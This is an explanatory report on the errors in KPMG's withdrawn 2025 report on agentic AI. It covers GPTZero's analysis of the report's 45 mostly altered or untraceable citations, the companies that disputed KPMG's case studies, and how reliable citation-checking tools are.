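# KPMG's 2025 Report on Agentic AI and Its Hallucinated Citations

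## What was the KPMG report, and how did its errors come to light?

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks, published *Total Experience: Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, a marketing report on how companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to serve their customers. In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. When the Financial Times contacted several organisations described in the report, they disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG withdrew the report.

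### KPMG and the business of free reports

The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit the accounts of large companies, advise on tax and sell management consulting. KPMG (2025) announced in December that its firms had 276,030 staff and revenue of $39.8 billion in the year to 30 September 2025. Its revenue grew the fastest of the four for the second year running, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Posts 5% Global Growth Boosted by Tax, Managed Services* (2025). KPMG's consulting arm, Advisory, grew by only 2.9%, against 6.0% for audit and 7.5% for tax and legal work.

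"KPMG" is a brand shared by firms in 138 countries and territories, by KPMG's count. Each firm is a separate legal entity, generally with local owners and managers, partly because the law in many countries requires audit firms to be locally owned. KPMG International, an English private company in London, coordinates the network but serves no clients. KPMG stresses that the international company and the national firms cannot bind one another, and that each firm is responsible for its own liabilities.

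KPMG International published *Total Experience*, and consulting groups in several countries then distributed it with their own partners as contacts. Copies therefore appeared on several KPMG websites, which is probably why the first news reports of the withdrawal said KPMG had removed the report from "some of its websites".

Consulting firms publish free reports like this one, which they call thought leadership, to show their expertise and attract clients. Large consultancies have published hundreds of them on AI in the past few years, according to a Financial Times article carried by Swissinfo, *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The same firms sell advice on adopting AI, including how to use it responsibly and avoid errors.

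*Total Experience* promotes KPMG's services and names no client that commissioned it. A page near the middle, headed "How KPMG can help", lists six kinds of work that KPMG firms do for customers, including "Deploy trusted AI and analytics". The back cover of the Belgian edition has the phone numbers and email addresses of five partners. The headline of The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* describes it as "designed to sell clients on AI adoption", which is fair, though KPMG was also offering new operating models, employee tools and dashboards.

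The report had no client to set terms for the work or inspect it. KPMG warned in the small print that it could not guarantee the accuracy of the information and that no one should act on it without professional advice.

### What KPMG meant by agentic AI

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely next words. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models. Because likely text is not always true, an LLM sometimes presents false or unsupported content as fact, which is usually called a hallucination. A common type is a reference to a nonexistent article with a believable title and date.

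Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An ordinary chatbot can tell a passenger when the next train leaves, while an AI agent could choose the train, buy the ticket and book another seat if the train was cancelled. KPMG similarly says that agentic systems can "independently sense, reason, and act", whereas traditional AI keeps to predefined tasks.

KPMG conceded that most markets were still at an earlier stage, using narrow AI models for single tasks such as fraud detection. But it also wrote that AI agents in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands were already coordinating customers' dealings across transport, finance and health. To support that claim, it needed examples of companies with working agents, not just chatbots or good forecasting models.

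### A customer survey and a set of case studies

*Total Experience* uses two different kinds of evidence. One is a survey, the Global Customer Experience Excellence study, which KPMG has run for 16 years. Consumers rate companies on six qualities that KPMG calls the Six Pillars: personalization, integrity, expectations, resolution, time and effort, and empathy. KPMG combines the ratings into one score per company and ranks the companies in each country.

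For the 2025–2026 edition, KPMG interviewed 80,594 people online in 16 countries. They gave 804,137 evaluations of 2,684 brands, or about ten per person and 300 per brand. KPMG describes each national sample as representative and balanced by age, gender and region. To evaluate a company, respondents had to have dealt with it in the previous six months, though visiting its website was enough. A brand needed a minimum number of responses to be ranked.

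The results are typical of customer research. Richer Sounds, an electronics retailer, came first in the UK, and H-E-B, a grocer, came first in the US. Healthcare was the highest-scoring sector and the public sector the lowest.

GPTZero did not challenge these scores, which are KPMG's own data and carry no citations. However, the report's text contradicts them in places. KPMG wrote that customers reported an improvement of 1–2 percent "across all markets and sectors", but the adjacent table shows that Türkiye's score fell by 2.4% and the US score rose by 0.1%. The average change for the 15 countries with a figure is about 0.85%, which is also below the claimed range. The text also puts healthcare 0.3% above the market average and banking 0.4% above it, but in the chart of sector scores healthcare is far ahead of banking, at 7.90 to 7.52. These errors could have happened without AI, but they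 suggest that nobody compared the numbers very closely.

The report's other evidence is its case studies. Most are in the fourth and last section, "Key insights by country and region", where each country has a page with its survey rankings and a few short accounts of how local organisations use AI. All 45 citations belong to this section, as GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out. Four longer case studies earlier in the report, on Emirates, Nike, Air Bank and H-E-B, have no citations.

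The British page shows how little the survey has to do with the case studies. KPMG's top five there, based on customers' ratings, are Richer Sounds, Nationwide, first direct, Emirates and John Lewis. The case studies are about Octopus Energy, the National Health Service in Greater Manchester and Transport for London, none of which is in the top five. They concern software that the three bodies run behind the scenes, which customers cannot report on. Someone rating a bus journey, for example, would not know whether an AI agent helped to manage the traffic.

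On a Belgian web page promoting *Total Experience*, KPMG wrote that findings from "a global sample of over 80,000 consumers" showed organisations moving to a predictive kind of service "powered by agentic AI". Nothing in KPMG's account of its method suggests that the survey could show this. Readers who wanted evidence that companies were using AI agents had to rely on the case studies and the sources KPMG cited for them.

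### The versions

Several documents share the title or the study, so they are easy to confuse. There is a global report, which is 46 pages long according to CXM's *KPMG’s Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends*, and there are national editions. GPTZero linked to the Belgian edition and found the editions generally identical except for who wrote the foreword and the contact details at the back. Five partners of KPMG in Belgium signed the Belgian foreword.

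KPMG's *Total Experience* also has a short executive summary. The survey covered 16 countries and did not include New Zealand, but KPMG's firm there promoted the report with its own introduction about how tough business had become in the country.

Some of KPMG's national firms wrote separate reports based on the same study. The British report is *The shift to agentic customer experience* (2025), and the Australian report is *The Big Shift* (2025). GPTZero's count of five accurate citations out of 45 does not apply to either. News reports mostly referred to the report that KPMG withdrew by its subtitle, *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*.

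### How the errors came to light

GPTZero's AI Detector estimates whether AI wrote a passage. Its Hallucination Check searches the open web and academic databases for each cited source and flags the references it cannot match. Fortune (2026) noted that critics have often faulted AI detectors for false positives, but GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, argues that looking for a cited source is a different class of problem because anyone can verify the answer.

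GPTZero found the KPMG report, *Total Experience*, through an automated pipeline that looks for published reports with hallucinated citations. It was the second such report GPTZero investigated in a series. A month earlier, EY had retracted a study after GPTZero found fake footnotes in it. GPTZero ran the KPMG report's citations through its tool, and a staff member also assessed them and looked for the most likely real source behind each. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* names Paul Esau as the author of the investigation.

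GPTZero had something to gain from a striking result, because it sells the tool it was demonstrating and ends the investigation by inviting readers to try it. The Financial Times therefore added important first-hand evidence that did not depend on how well GPTZero's tools work. Its reporters contacted the organisations themselves, including the Swiss bank UBS, which called KPMG's description of its AI systems "factually incorrect" and said it would ask KPMG to remove the false claims.

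The main dates are these:

- 28 October 2025: KPMG publishes the report. The document itself gives only the month. The day comes from AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, whose editor calls it the most specific date available.
- Thursday 11 June 2026: KPMG removes the report from some of its websites. The Financial Times wrote only "on Thursday", and its article came out the next day.
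- Friday 12 June 2026: GPTZero publishes its investigation, by the AI Incident Database's dating. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, gives the same date for the Financial Times article.
- Saturday 13 June 2026: Wider coverage follows, including The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) and The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

If the October date is right, the report had been online for about seven and a half months when KPMG began to take it down. KPMG did so after enquiries from the Financial Times and, according to these dates, a day before either GPTZero's findings or the newspaper's story became public.

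## What was wrong with the 45 citations?

Most of the citations had the wrong title, and many also had the wrong author or date, but most of the sources seem to be real. For 33 of the 45 citations, GPTZero found a web page or document that KPMG probably meant. It could not identify a source for the other 12. GPTZero did not show that KPMG, or any software KPMG used, had invented a source outright.

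### How GPTZero checked them

GPTZero's automated search picked *Total Experience* because its citations looked suspicious, so the result doesn't show how accurate citations in consulting reports usually are. The 45 citations then went through Hallucination Check, and a human reviewer gave each one a verdict.

*How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, by GPTZero employees Shmatko and Esau, describes how the tool checks citations. The tool splits each citation into up to six parts: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier that most academic articles have). It then searches for the source in GPTZero's own database, in outside bibliographic databases and on the open web. It ranks the results by how similar they are to the citation and compares the best candidates with it part by part.

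A citation can have a different word in the title and still be right. The first Harry Potter book, for example, is about the *Philosopher's Stone* on British covers and the *Sorcerer's Stone* on American ones. But changing one word of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* may give the title of a different book, or of no book at all. Counting the letters that differ would not separate these cases, so the tool also compares the meanings of the words. It uses an LLM when simpler matching is inconclusive.

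Fixed rules then put the citation into one of five classes: exist, exist with minor issues, fake, unknown or unsure. If the title or authors don't match, the citation counts as fake, even if the publisher and date are right. A wrong year alone is only a minor issue.

Consulting reports are a bad fit for this method. An academic reference usually names the authors and gives the full title, the journal and often a DOI. KPMG's endnotes generally give a title, a publisher or website, and a year. Many start with an author, but it is usually a company also named elsewhere in the note. None of the endnotes has a web address. Citation 8 reads, in full, "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." Alza is a Czech online shop, and the closest match GPTZero found was a page titled "Alza".

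When a citation has no web address or person's name, a checker has to rely almost entirely on the title. If the title is wrong too, the checker has to guess from the company and the subject which press release KPMG meant. Web pages are also less permanent than journal articles, so a company could have retitled or deleted a page between October, when KPMG published the report, and June, when GPTZero reported its findings.

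GPTZero's tool highlighted most of the 45 citations in red because it flags a paraphrased title or a wrong author as a possible hallucination. The reviewer wanted to be fair to KPMG, so they applied a narrower definition of hallucination than GPTZero uses for academic papers, then sorted the citations into four groups.

### The verdicts

| GPTZero's verdict | Citations | Usual reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
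| Exist | 5 | The citation identifies a real source well enough | 40 (İşbank) |
| Unsure | 12 | There is a probable source, but the title is wrong | 23 (ING) |
| Hallucination | 16 | There is a probable source, but the title is wrong and so is the author or date | 2 (Intellihub), 9 (BNP Paribas) |
| Unable to determine | 12 | The citation has too little detail to settle on a source | 36 (Kanton Zürich) |

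The published figures come from this table. The five accurate citations are marked "Exist". The 28 citations with paraphrased or fake parts are the 12 marked "Unsure" and the 16 marked "Hallucination". The 12 that GPTZero called too vague or flawed are marked "Unable to determine".

GPTZero also wrote that 40 of the 45 titles were fake and that at least 16 citations were hallucinations. The 40 are all the citations not marked "Exist", and the 16 are the ones among them with the worst verdict.

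The figure of 40 is too high. It includes the 12 vague citations, which GPTZero criticizes only for lacking detail, and it is hard to know that a title is fake without knowing which source it belongs to. It also includes the ING citation, whose title GPTZero describes as "similar" to the real one. A better figure is 27, the number of titles GPTZero marks as wrong in its list of verdicts.

The entries vary a lot. GPTZero called citation 2 a hallucination. In it, KPMG cited the Australian energy company Intellihub for "Zelora: Home Electrification Made Accessible with Smart Technology", dated September 2024. GPTZero found an announcement with a different date, called "Intellihub and Bunnings Launch Zelora: A Game-Changer for Home Electrification in Australia". Both titles are about the same product, and a search for "Zelora" would probably find the announcement. But KPMG's title shares only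 "Zelora" and "home electrification" with the real one, and it leaves out Bunnings, the retailer that helped launch the product.

Citation 9 differs more from its source. KPMG cited "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys", published by The Banking Scene. The source is probably "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice", which shares only the words "AI Integration" with the cited title. KPMG also named the French bank BNP Paribas as the author, when it was only the article's subject. KPMG made this mistake repeatedly in its endnotes. For example, City AM reports that KPMG credited a Surrey blogger's post about Transport for London to Transport for London itself.

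The errors in the ING citation (number 23) are much milder. KPMG cited a Computer Weekly article as "Transforming Operations via Agentic AI", but the real headline is "ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI". KPMG changed "through" to "via" and listed the bank as the author instead of naming it in the title. GPTZero marked the citation "Unsure", which seems harsh, since most readers could find the article in one search.

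Citation 36 attributes "Digital Health Growth: News and Press Releases" (2025) to the Swiss canton of Zürich. That could be the name of a whole website section. GPTZero found a page on the canton's site called "Growth Engine for Digital Health in Switzerland", which may well be the intended source, but GPTZero did not confirm the match.

GPTZero had no complaint about citation 40, on the Turkish bank İşbank. The title KPMG gave includes the name of the bank's assistant, Maxi, and a figure of over 55 million conversations. GPTZero lists the matching page under a shorter title, "Isbank's Personal Assistant Maxi and Capabilities". Perhaps KPMG copied the headline on the page and GPTZero copied the title from the browser tab. If so, a program that compared only those two titles could have rejected a good citation.

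Some of the citations to sources that exist still had errors. The one for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo had a title that was close but not exact and the wrong year, though GPTZero acknowledged that the year might depend on when KPMG looked at the page. An article about UBS in FinTech Magazine had the wrong author, and one from Fast Company Middle East had the wrong year. That leaves two of the 45 citations in which GPTZero found no errors, both about Turkish banks, İşbank and Garanti BBVA.

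The verdicts are not very clearly separated. GPTZero accepted "Digital Transformation Overview" as a match for Intesa Sanpaolo's "Digital transformation for the bank", but ING's title is at least as close to its original. GPTZero also found a wrong title and author in two British citations, but marked the one about the National Health Service in Greater Manchester "Unsure" and the one about Transport for London "Hallucination". Most entries follow a pattern, though. Ten of the 12 "Unsure" citations have only a wrong title, while 14 of the 16 "Hallucination" citations also have a wrong author or date. A second reviewer might still change several of the verdicts. GPTZero mentions only one in-house expert for the KPMG list, whereas Shmatko and Esau had at least two people label each of the difficult citations they used to test the tool.

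### Altered sources, not invented ones

Some news coverage gave the impression that most of the sources did not exist. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* said some citations were "totally fake" and many others "either totally false or significantly distorted". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* called the citations and case studies "mostly fabricated or misattributed". City AM repeated the figure of 40 fake titles but left out GPTZero's next point, that most of them seemed to be loose paraphrases of real titles.

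Other outlets were more accurate. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* correctly gave the split of five, 28 and 12, but also referred to "fake footnotes all over the report". The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* described the citations as mostly loose paraphrases, which is about right. The AI Incident Database said only that the other citations contained flawed details.

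GPTZero is partly to blame for the confusion because it used "fake" both for titles with no basis and for reworded versions of real titles. A reader who sees "40 of 45 are fake" will naturally assume that 40 of the cited articles don't exist.

A reader can't check a claim against a source that doesn't exist. With an altered reference to a real page, a determined reader can still find the page and see whether it supports the claim. But altered references can also be harder to notice, because a quick search brings up a page about the right company and product, and a busy editor may stop there.

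### What counts as a hallucinated citation?

GPTZero calls the 45 citations "vibe citations", which it defines as citations that "likely resulted from the use of generative AI". It looks for errors that are common in text from LLMs and rare in text by people. These include combining or paraphrasing the titles, authors or other details of real sources, and making up an author, title, publisher or web address. The definition also covers smaller changes to a real reference, such as guessing a first name from an initial, adding or dropping authors, or lengthening or shortening the title.

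It leaves out ordinary human mistakes, including obvious misspellings, dead links and missing details such as page numbers. GPTZero gives the example of "Deep learning", a well-known paper by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A citation is flawed if it misspells the title as "Deep leaning", but hallucinated if it credits the paper to "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in a different journal.

The term came from GPTZero's head of machine learning, according to Shmatko, Adam and colleagues in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They had considered "fake citations" but found it "too morally charged". GPTZero did, however, use the word "fake" to describe KPMG's titles.

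The number of fake citations in KPMG's report depends heavily on the definition of "fake". *How to Check for AI Hallucinations (With Examples & Detection Methods)*, a guide by GPTZero's Barlow, describes a fake citation as one whose source does not exist. By that standard, GPTZero confirmed no fakes in KPMG's list. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of citation-checking tools, uses a stricter rule. It classes a citation as fake if its title, author, web address, publication or year is inconsistent with the record, with some tolerance for variations. That rule could cover up to 31 of KPMG's citations: the 28 altered ones and the three marked "Exist" that have a wrong author or year.

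*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) also describes a citation checker, which has a third class for citations that need human review. The checker automatically puts blog posts and other non-academic sources in this class, because people cite them in too many different ways for software to judge consistently. Most of KPMG's sources were press releases, company web pages and trade articles, so the checker would have left nearly the whole list for human review.

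spinellis.gr's *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* takes yet another approach and includes references to real sources that do not support the claim. To apply that definition, someone has to read the sources. Matching titles is not enough.

Calling something a vibe citation also implies that AI probably produced it, but a wrong title alone doesn't show who or what got it wrong. Toby Murray, commenting on paper reviews at a computer security conference, complained in May 2026 that reviewers were treating minor bibliography errors as possible hallucinations when the cause was unclear. He pointed out that older citation software makes mistakes too. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) quoted him in connection with a later GPTZero investigation. It advised readers to treat the citations as flagged under GPTZero's definition, not as proven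 nonexistent studies, although its own headline called them fake.

### Were these just formatting errors?

GPTZero expected KPMG's defenders to say that citations which lead to real sources, however strangely, have formatting problems and are not hallucinations.

In January 2026, GPTZero reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a related argument from the conference's board, which suggested that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference. In that case, the source could be real and the research sound even though the reference was wrong.

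Even a citation that looks completely invented may have started from a real source. In one of the NeurIPS papers, GPTZero found a reference whose title and authors matched nothing. The paper's authors explained that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and they supplied the correct one. It was a real paper with a different title, and of the authors named in the bad reference, only the first had written it.

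GPTZero accepts that most of KPMG's citations can be traced to a source. But it argues that the errors are too consistent and glaring to be human, and that calling them "formatting issues" ignores how many titles, authors and dates were paraphrased or made up. It adds that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, used similar language in May 2025, when journalists found false references in a government health report.

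GPTZero is mostly right about this. Formatting means things like the order of the parts, italics and punctuation. Reformatting "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys" would not produce the headline that The Banking Scene published, because the words are different. A reader would type those words into a search engine to find the article.

The objection is stronger for the author names. Nearly all of KPMG's endnotes open with the name of the company in the case study, so perhaps KPMG meant the name as a label, not as a claim about who wrote the article. If so, the ING citation is almost correct. But KPMG did not do this consistently. The citation about UBS opens with the magazine's name, and the one about Garanti BBVA opens with the name of its parent company. Labelling also would not explain the wrong titles and dates.

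The formatting argument is a weak defence anyway. Citations are meant to let readers check claims, and a specialist with a purpose-built search tool could not confidently identify 12 of the sources.

### How reliable is Hallucination Check?

GPTZero claims its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It says the tool wrongly flags sound citations at a higher rate than it misses flawed ones, because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online. The investigation includes no figure for these false positives.

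Shmatko and Esau do give one. They tested the tool on 98 difficult citations from earlier GPTZero investigations, including some of consulting reports, and it identified 49 of the 52 fakes, or 94%. They also ran it on 419 real citations from peer-reviewed papers, and it flagged two as fake. In these tests, the tool missed fakes at a much higher rate than it flagged real citations, the opposite of what GPTZero wrote in the KPMG investigation.

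Some of the discrepancy may come from what counts as a flag. The tool found only a partial match for another 26 of the 419 real citations and could not classify two more. If all of these count as flags, the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 7%.

Two groups outside GPTZero have tested the tool, and both found it much less accurate. Shi and colleagues used one set of citations with deliberate errors and another with errors from real papers. Li and colleagues used citations that an LLM had altered in one place each.

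| Test of GPTZero's tool | Bad citations caught | Real citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and Esau | 49 of 52 (94%) | 2 of 419 (0.5%) |
| Shi and colleagues, deliberate errors | 1,809 of 2,500 (72%) | 623 of 3,586 (17%) |
| Shi and colleagues, errors from real papers | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| Li and colleagues | 757 of 1,122 (67%) | 372 of 1,001 (37%) |

These tests are independent of GPTZero, but both groups had a stake in the results because each had built a competing tool. In both papers, the group's own tool did best overall. The tests also counted errors that GPTZero treats as minor. A citation with the right title and authors but the wrong year counts as fake in these tests, while under GPTZero's rules it would normally count as a real source. This difference may explain many of the misses, but not the false alarms, because those citations were correct.

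The messy citations in real papers seem to be hard for software in general to verify. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real citations in the same set, slightly more than GPTZero's tool did. All of these were academic references, which should be easier to trace than KPMG's endnotes.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools, none of them their own, on 104 references that they had verified by hand. They did not test GPTZero's product. Of the 104 references, 71 were sound and 33 were bad. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. The tool that found the most bad references, 32 of the 33, also flagged about half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr concluded that such tools are useful for a first pass and that a person should check whatever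 the tools flag.

A made-up example shows why the person is so important. Suppose a company scans 1,000 citations from many reports, 20 of them bad, with a tool that catches 99% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The tool will flag virtually all 20 bad citations, but it will also flag 98 of the 980 good ones, so only about one flag in six will be right. If 500 of the citations were bad, the same tool would flag 495 bad ones and 50 good ones, and about nine flags in ten would be right. When bad citations are rare, as they hopefully are in most reports, most of a tool's flags can therefore be wrong even if it catches 99% of the bad citations.

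GPTZero's staff give much the same advice. Shmatko and Esau write that a scan "provides evidence; it is not an oracle", and Barlow recommends that a person make the final decision. GPTZero's staff did review the citations in KPMG's report, and the case against them does not depend much on the tool's accuracy. GPTZero published each citation next to its probable source, so readers can compare the two titles themselves. The tool's weaknesses matter more for the 12 vague citations, where failing to find a source proves very little.

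Still, GPTZero sells the tool, and its investigations bring in customers. After it reported 50 hallucinated citations in papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference, ICLR hired the company to check future submissions, its chief executive told Goldman. This gives GPTZero a reason to prefer a broad definition of hallucination and a headline figure like "only five of 45". But it disclosed the milder verdicts, and readers who think it was too hard on ING can look up the Computer Weekly article.

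## Were the report's examples of companies using AI true?

Many of the examples weren't true as KPMG described them. The Financial Times put KPMG's claims to four organisations, and none confirmed KPMG's account. GPTZero compared 33 claims with the sources KPMG cited and found full support for only 12. Most of those 12 had little to do with AI agents, which *Total Experience* was supposed to be about.

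A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. Even an accurate reference can lead to a page about something else. The cited page may also support the claim when the reference to it was written carelessly.

### The replies to the Financial Times

On the Swiss page of its report, KPMG wrote that UBS "integrates AI agents across investment advisory, risk management, and compliance monitoring", using a platform the bank developed with Microsoft. KPMG cited a FinTech Magazine article on how UBS uses Microsoft's AI. The article exists, but GPTZero found no description of agentic behaviour in it. A UBS spokesperson called KPMG's assertions "factually incorrect", according to a Financial Times article that Swissinfo republished.

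The UBS platform is real, and Microsoft (2025) published its own account of it nine months before KPMG's report came out. UBS had built two AI assistants, together called UBS Red, to help client advisers find information. The bank had digitized about 60,000 investment and product documents so that staff could query them when preparing for meetings. The assistants don't fit KPMG's own definition of agentic AI, which has to act independently. Microsoft also mentioned insights for the bank's risk professionals, but no agents that monitor compliance.

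UBS does say it uses agentic AI. Fintech News reported that when the bank appointed a chief artificial intelligence officer to start in January 2026, its technology chief, Mike Dargan, spoke of "our use of traditional, generative, and agentic AI". The bank had over 300 AI use cases at the time. So UBS was probably rejecting KPMG's specific claims, not denying that it had any agents. Its published reply is only two words, and it's unclear whether UBS objected to the claim about agents, the three areas of work or both.

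KPMG claimed that AI agents help Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) passengers "plan, book, and optimize journeys" according to their preferences, real-time conditions and carbon impact. The likely source is the railway's web page about multimodal mobility, which means combining trains with other transport such as buses and shared vehicles. GPTZero found no mention of AI agents on that page. A spokesperson for the railway told the Financial Times that the claim was "not accurate".

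KPMG wrote that Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport, was using AI agents to predict and manage congestion, personalize updates for commuters and coordinate different kinds of transport. TfL called the claim "misleading". KPMG's source was apparently a blog post about AI and transport in London, but GPTZero found no mention of AI agents in it.

TfL's word, "misleading", is weaker than "incorrect", and KPMG's claim may be partly true. TfL's *Innovative new technology set to make roads in London safer and smarter* describes software that simulates roadworks to predict how much congestion they will cause, and an AI tool that searches social media for signs of disruption. Both give information to staff, who can then respond. In KPMG's version, AI agents manage the congestion. TfL did not give this as its reason for objecting, but the difference is large enough to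 explain why it used the word "misleading".

KPMG claimed that AI was predicting hospital readmissions, triaging patients and automating referrals in Greater Manchester's health service, and that "intelligent agents" were working across multiple providers. In the mildest of the responses, a spokesperson for the service said this "doesn't really align" with the press release KPMG seemed to have used.

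That press release, Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Greater Manchester leads national roll out of a new AI solution* (2024), describes a tool from the company Annalise.ai that seven NHS trusts were adopting. The tool can detect up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray. If it finds a possible lung cancer, it alerts the person reporting on the X-ray in under a minute, so they can look at the suspicious images first. Three of the trusts had started using it when the press release came out.

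Parts of KPMG's claim seem to come from the press release. Moving suspicious X-rays up the queue is a kind of triage, and the seven trusts could be the "multiple providers". But the press release doesn't mention readmissions, automated referrals or agents. The spokesperson commented only on whether the claim matched the press release, so the health service in Greater Manchester may still use other AI for some of these tasks.

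These replies are better evidence than a comparison of texts, because an organisation can find out what software it runs. A bank or railway also has little apparent reason to deny using a technology that many companies like to advertise. However, four organisations are a small share of those in the report, and the Financial Times did not pick them at random. GPTZero had marked all four claims as unsupported, and the organisations' answers were consistent with that.

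### Mistaken companies, dates and agents

GPTZero gave several more examples but reported no replies from the companies. The most detailed is about Verbund, Austria's leading electricity provider. KPMG wrote that Verbund uses AI agents to analyze demand, weather forecasts and grid conditions, and to shift power between solar, hydro and stored energy. It added that Verbund connects households, smart appliances and electric vehicles in an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem".

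The source seems to be Verbund's announcement that its venture capital unit was leading a funding round for Qurrent, a Swedish start-up founded in 2022. Qurrent's AI platform connects equipment such as solar panels and batteries, decides when to use or store power, and trades it on energy markets. This could loosely be called agentic, but the platform belongs to Qurrent, and Verbund announced an investment, not plans to run its own power plants with the software. Qurrent also designed the platform for commercial and industrial equipment, so the households and smart appliances in KPMG's account must have come from somewhere else.

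GPTZero concluded that KPMG had confused the two companies and made up the household details. The endnote shows the confusion, naming Verbund as the author and Qurrent in the title. A reader who followed the reference would not find the household details, but they might have come from another source that KPMG did not cite.

KPMG claimed that the East Japan Railway Company (JR East) uses AI agents to recommend ways to travel, predict disruptions and suggest "value-added experiences", but the document it cited is from 2019.

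The document is probably an announcement that JR East had joined the MaaS Alliance, a group based in Brussels. MaaS, or mobility as a service, lets people plan, book and pay for several kinds of transport in one place. JR East's *MaaS Alliance への加盟について* (2019) explains that the company had set up a MaaS department that April and wanted to exchange ideas with organisations in other countries. The MaaS Alliance's English version quoted JR East's plan for a "Mobility Linkage Platform", where passengers could find information, buy services and pay fares.

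According to GPTZero, the press release doesn't mention AI, and it came out about five years before companies could buy agentic AI. GPTZero therefore considers KPMG's claims "probably fabricated". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because JR East could have added agents to its platform in the six years between the press release and KPMG's report. But KPMG can't have learned about them from this press release. KPMG's endnote includes the year 2019, so an editor could have spotted the problem just by comparing the note with the text.

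KPMG's mistake about the Dutch telecom company KPN seems to involve the word "agent". KPMG wrote that, "using agents", KPN can resolve faults autonomously and personalize customer support, and cited a customer story on Microsoft's website. GPTZero found that the agents in that story are people. The story's real title includes the phrase "empowers its workforce", which is missing from the title in KPMG's endnote.

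The mistake is understandable, because companies have long called their service and sales staff agents. On the Japanese page, KPMG praised the insurer Meiji Yasuda for having "empowered agents with AI-driven tools", presumably meaning human insurance agents. A few pages later, in the section on KPN, it used the word to mean software.

GPTZero also found errors in parts of the report that had no citations. On the British page, KPMG wrote that Emirates had launched Sara, "a mobile chatbot that can converse directly with passengers" and change their flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot assistant that the airline introduced in 2023, and it can't change bookings. GPTZero rated the claim about conversing with passengers as partly true.

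KPMG's description of the robot, Sara, was more accurate than GPTZero's summary suggests. KPMG introduced Sara as an example of "physical AI", meaning AI in machines such as robots, and "mobile chatbot" could be a clumsy description of a robot that moves around and talks. The claim about changing flights is a more serious problem, because that ability would bring Sara much closer to being an AI agent.

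Some of the other errors were outdated information. KPMG said the French healthcare company Doctolib had over 80 million users and over 300,000 healthcare professionals, but Doctolib claims 90 million and 500,000. GPTZero thinks KPMG's numbers are from 2022. KPMG also described the French railway SNCF's "Assistant SNCF" app as if it were current, although SNCF replaced it around 2022.

### How many claims had support?

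GPTZero did not try to check every claim in the report because, it said, the citations were too poor. It called its results selective. It left out the 12 citations where it couldn't settle on a source. For the other 33, a reviewer judged whether the probable source supported what KPMG had written. The table below combines those judgements with GPTZero's verdicts on the citations themselves. GPTZero did not combine the two lists, so the counts are this report's own calculation.

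| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Unable to determine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 45 |

GPTZero wrote that "around half" of the claims with citations appeared to be fake or misattributed, but did not explain how it got this figure. It probably added the 14 unsupported claims to the 7 partly supported ones, which gives 21 of 45, or 47%. That treats the 12 claims it didn't assess as fully supported. Of the 33 it did assess, 64% lacked full support. If the other 12 did too, the share for the whole list would be 73%.

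"Fake" is too strong a word for many of the 21 claims, though. GPTZero tested whether a source supported each claim, and a true claim can have a bad source. For most of these claims, nobody has published a response from the company. The partly supported claims also include some like the Doctolib one, where the company and its service are real but the numbers are old.

A few of the verdicts are also debatable. GPTZero marked the source for Sun Life Philippines as not supporting the claim because it doesn't directly mention agentic AI. But KPMG didn't mention agents in that case study either. It wrote that the insurer had begun using Munich Re software to automate underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. GPTZero marked the Mercedes-Benz claim as only partially supported because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that concerns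 the source's quality rather than its content. GPTZero marked the claim about the German retailer Otto as unsupported without giving a reason.

The general result doesn't depend on the verdicts for Sun Life and Mercedes-Benz. If both counted as supported, 19 claims would still lack full support, which is 42% of the 45 claims, or 58% of the 33 that GPTZero assessed.

### Good citations with bad claims

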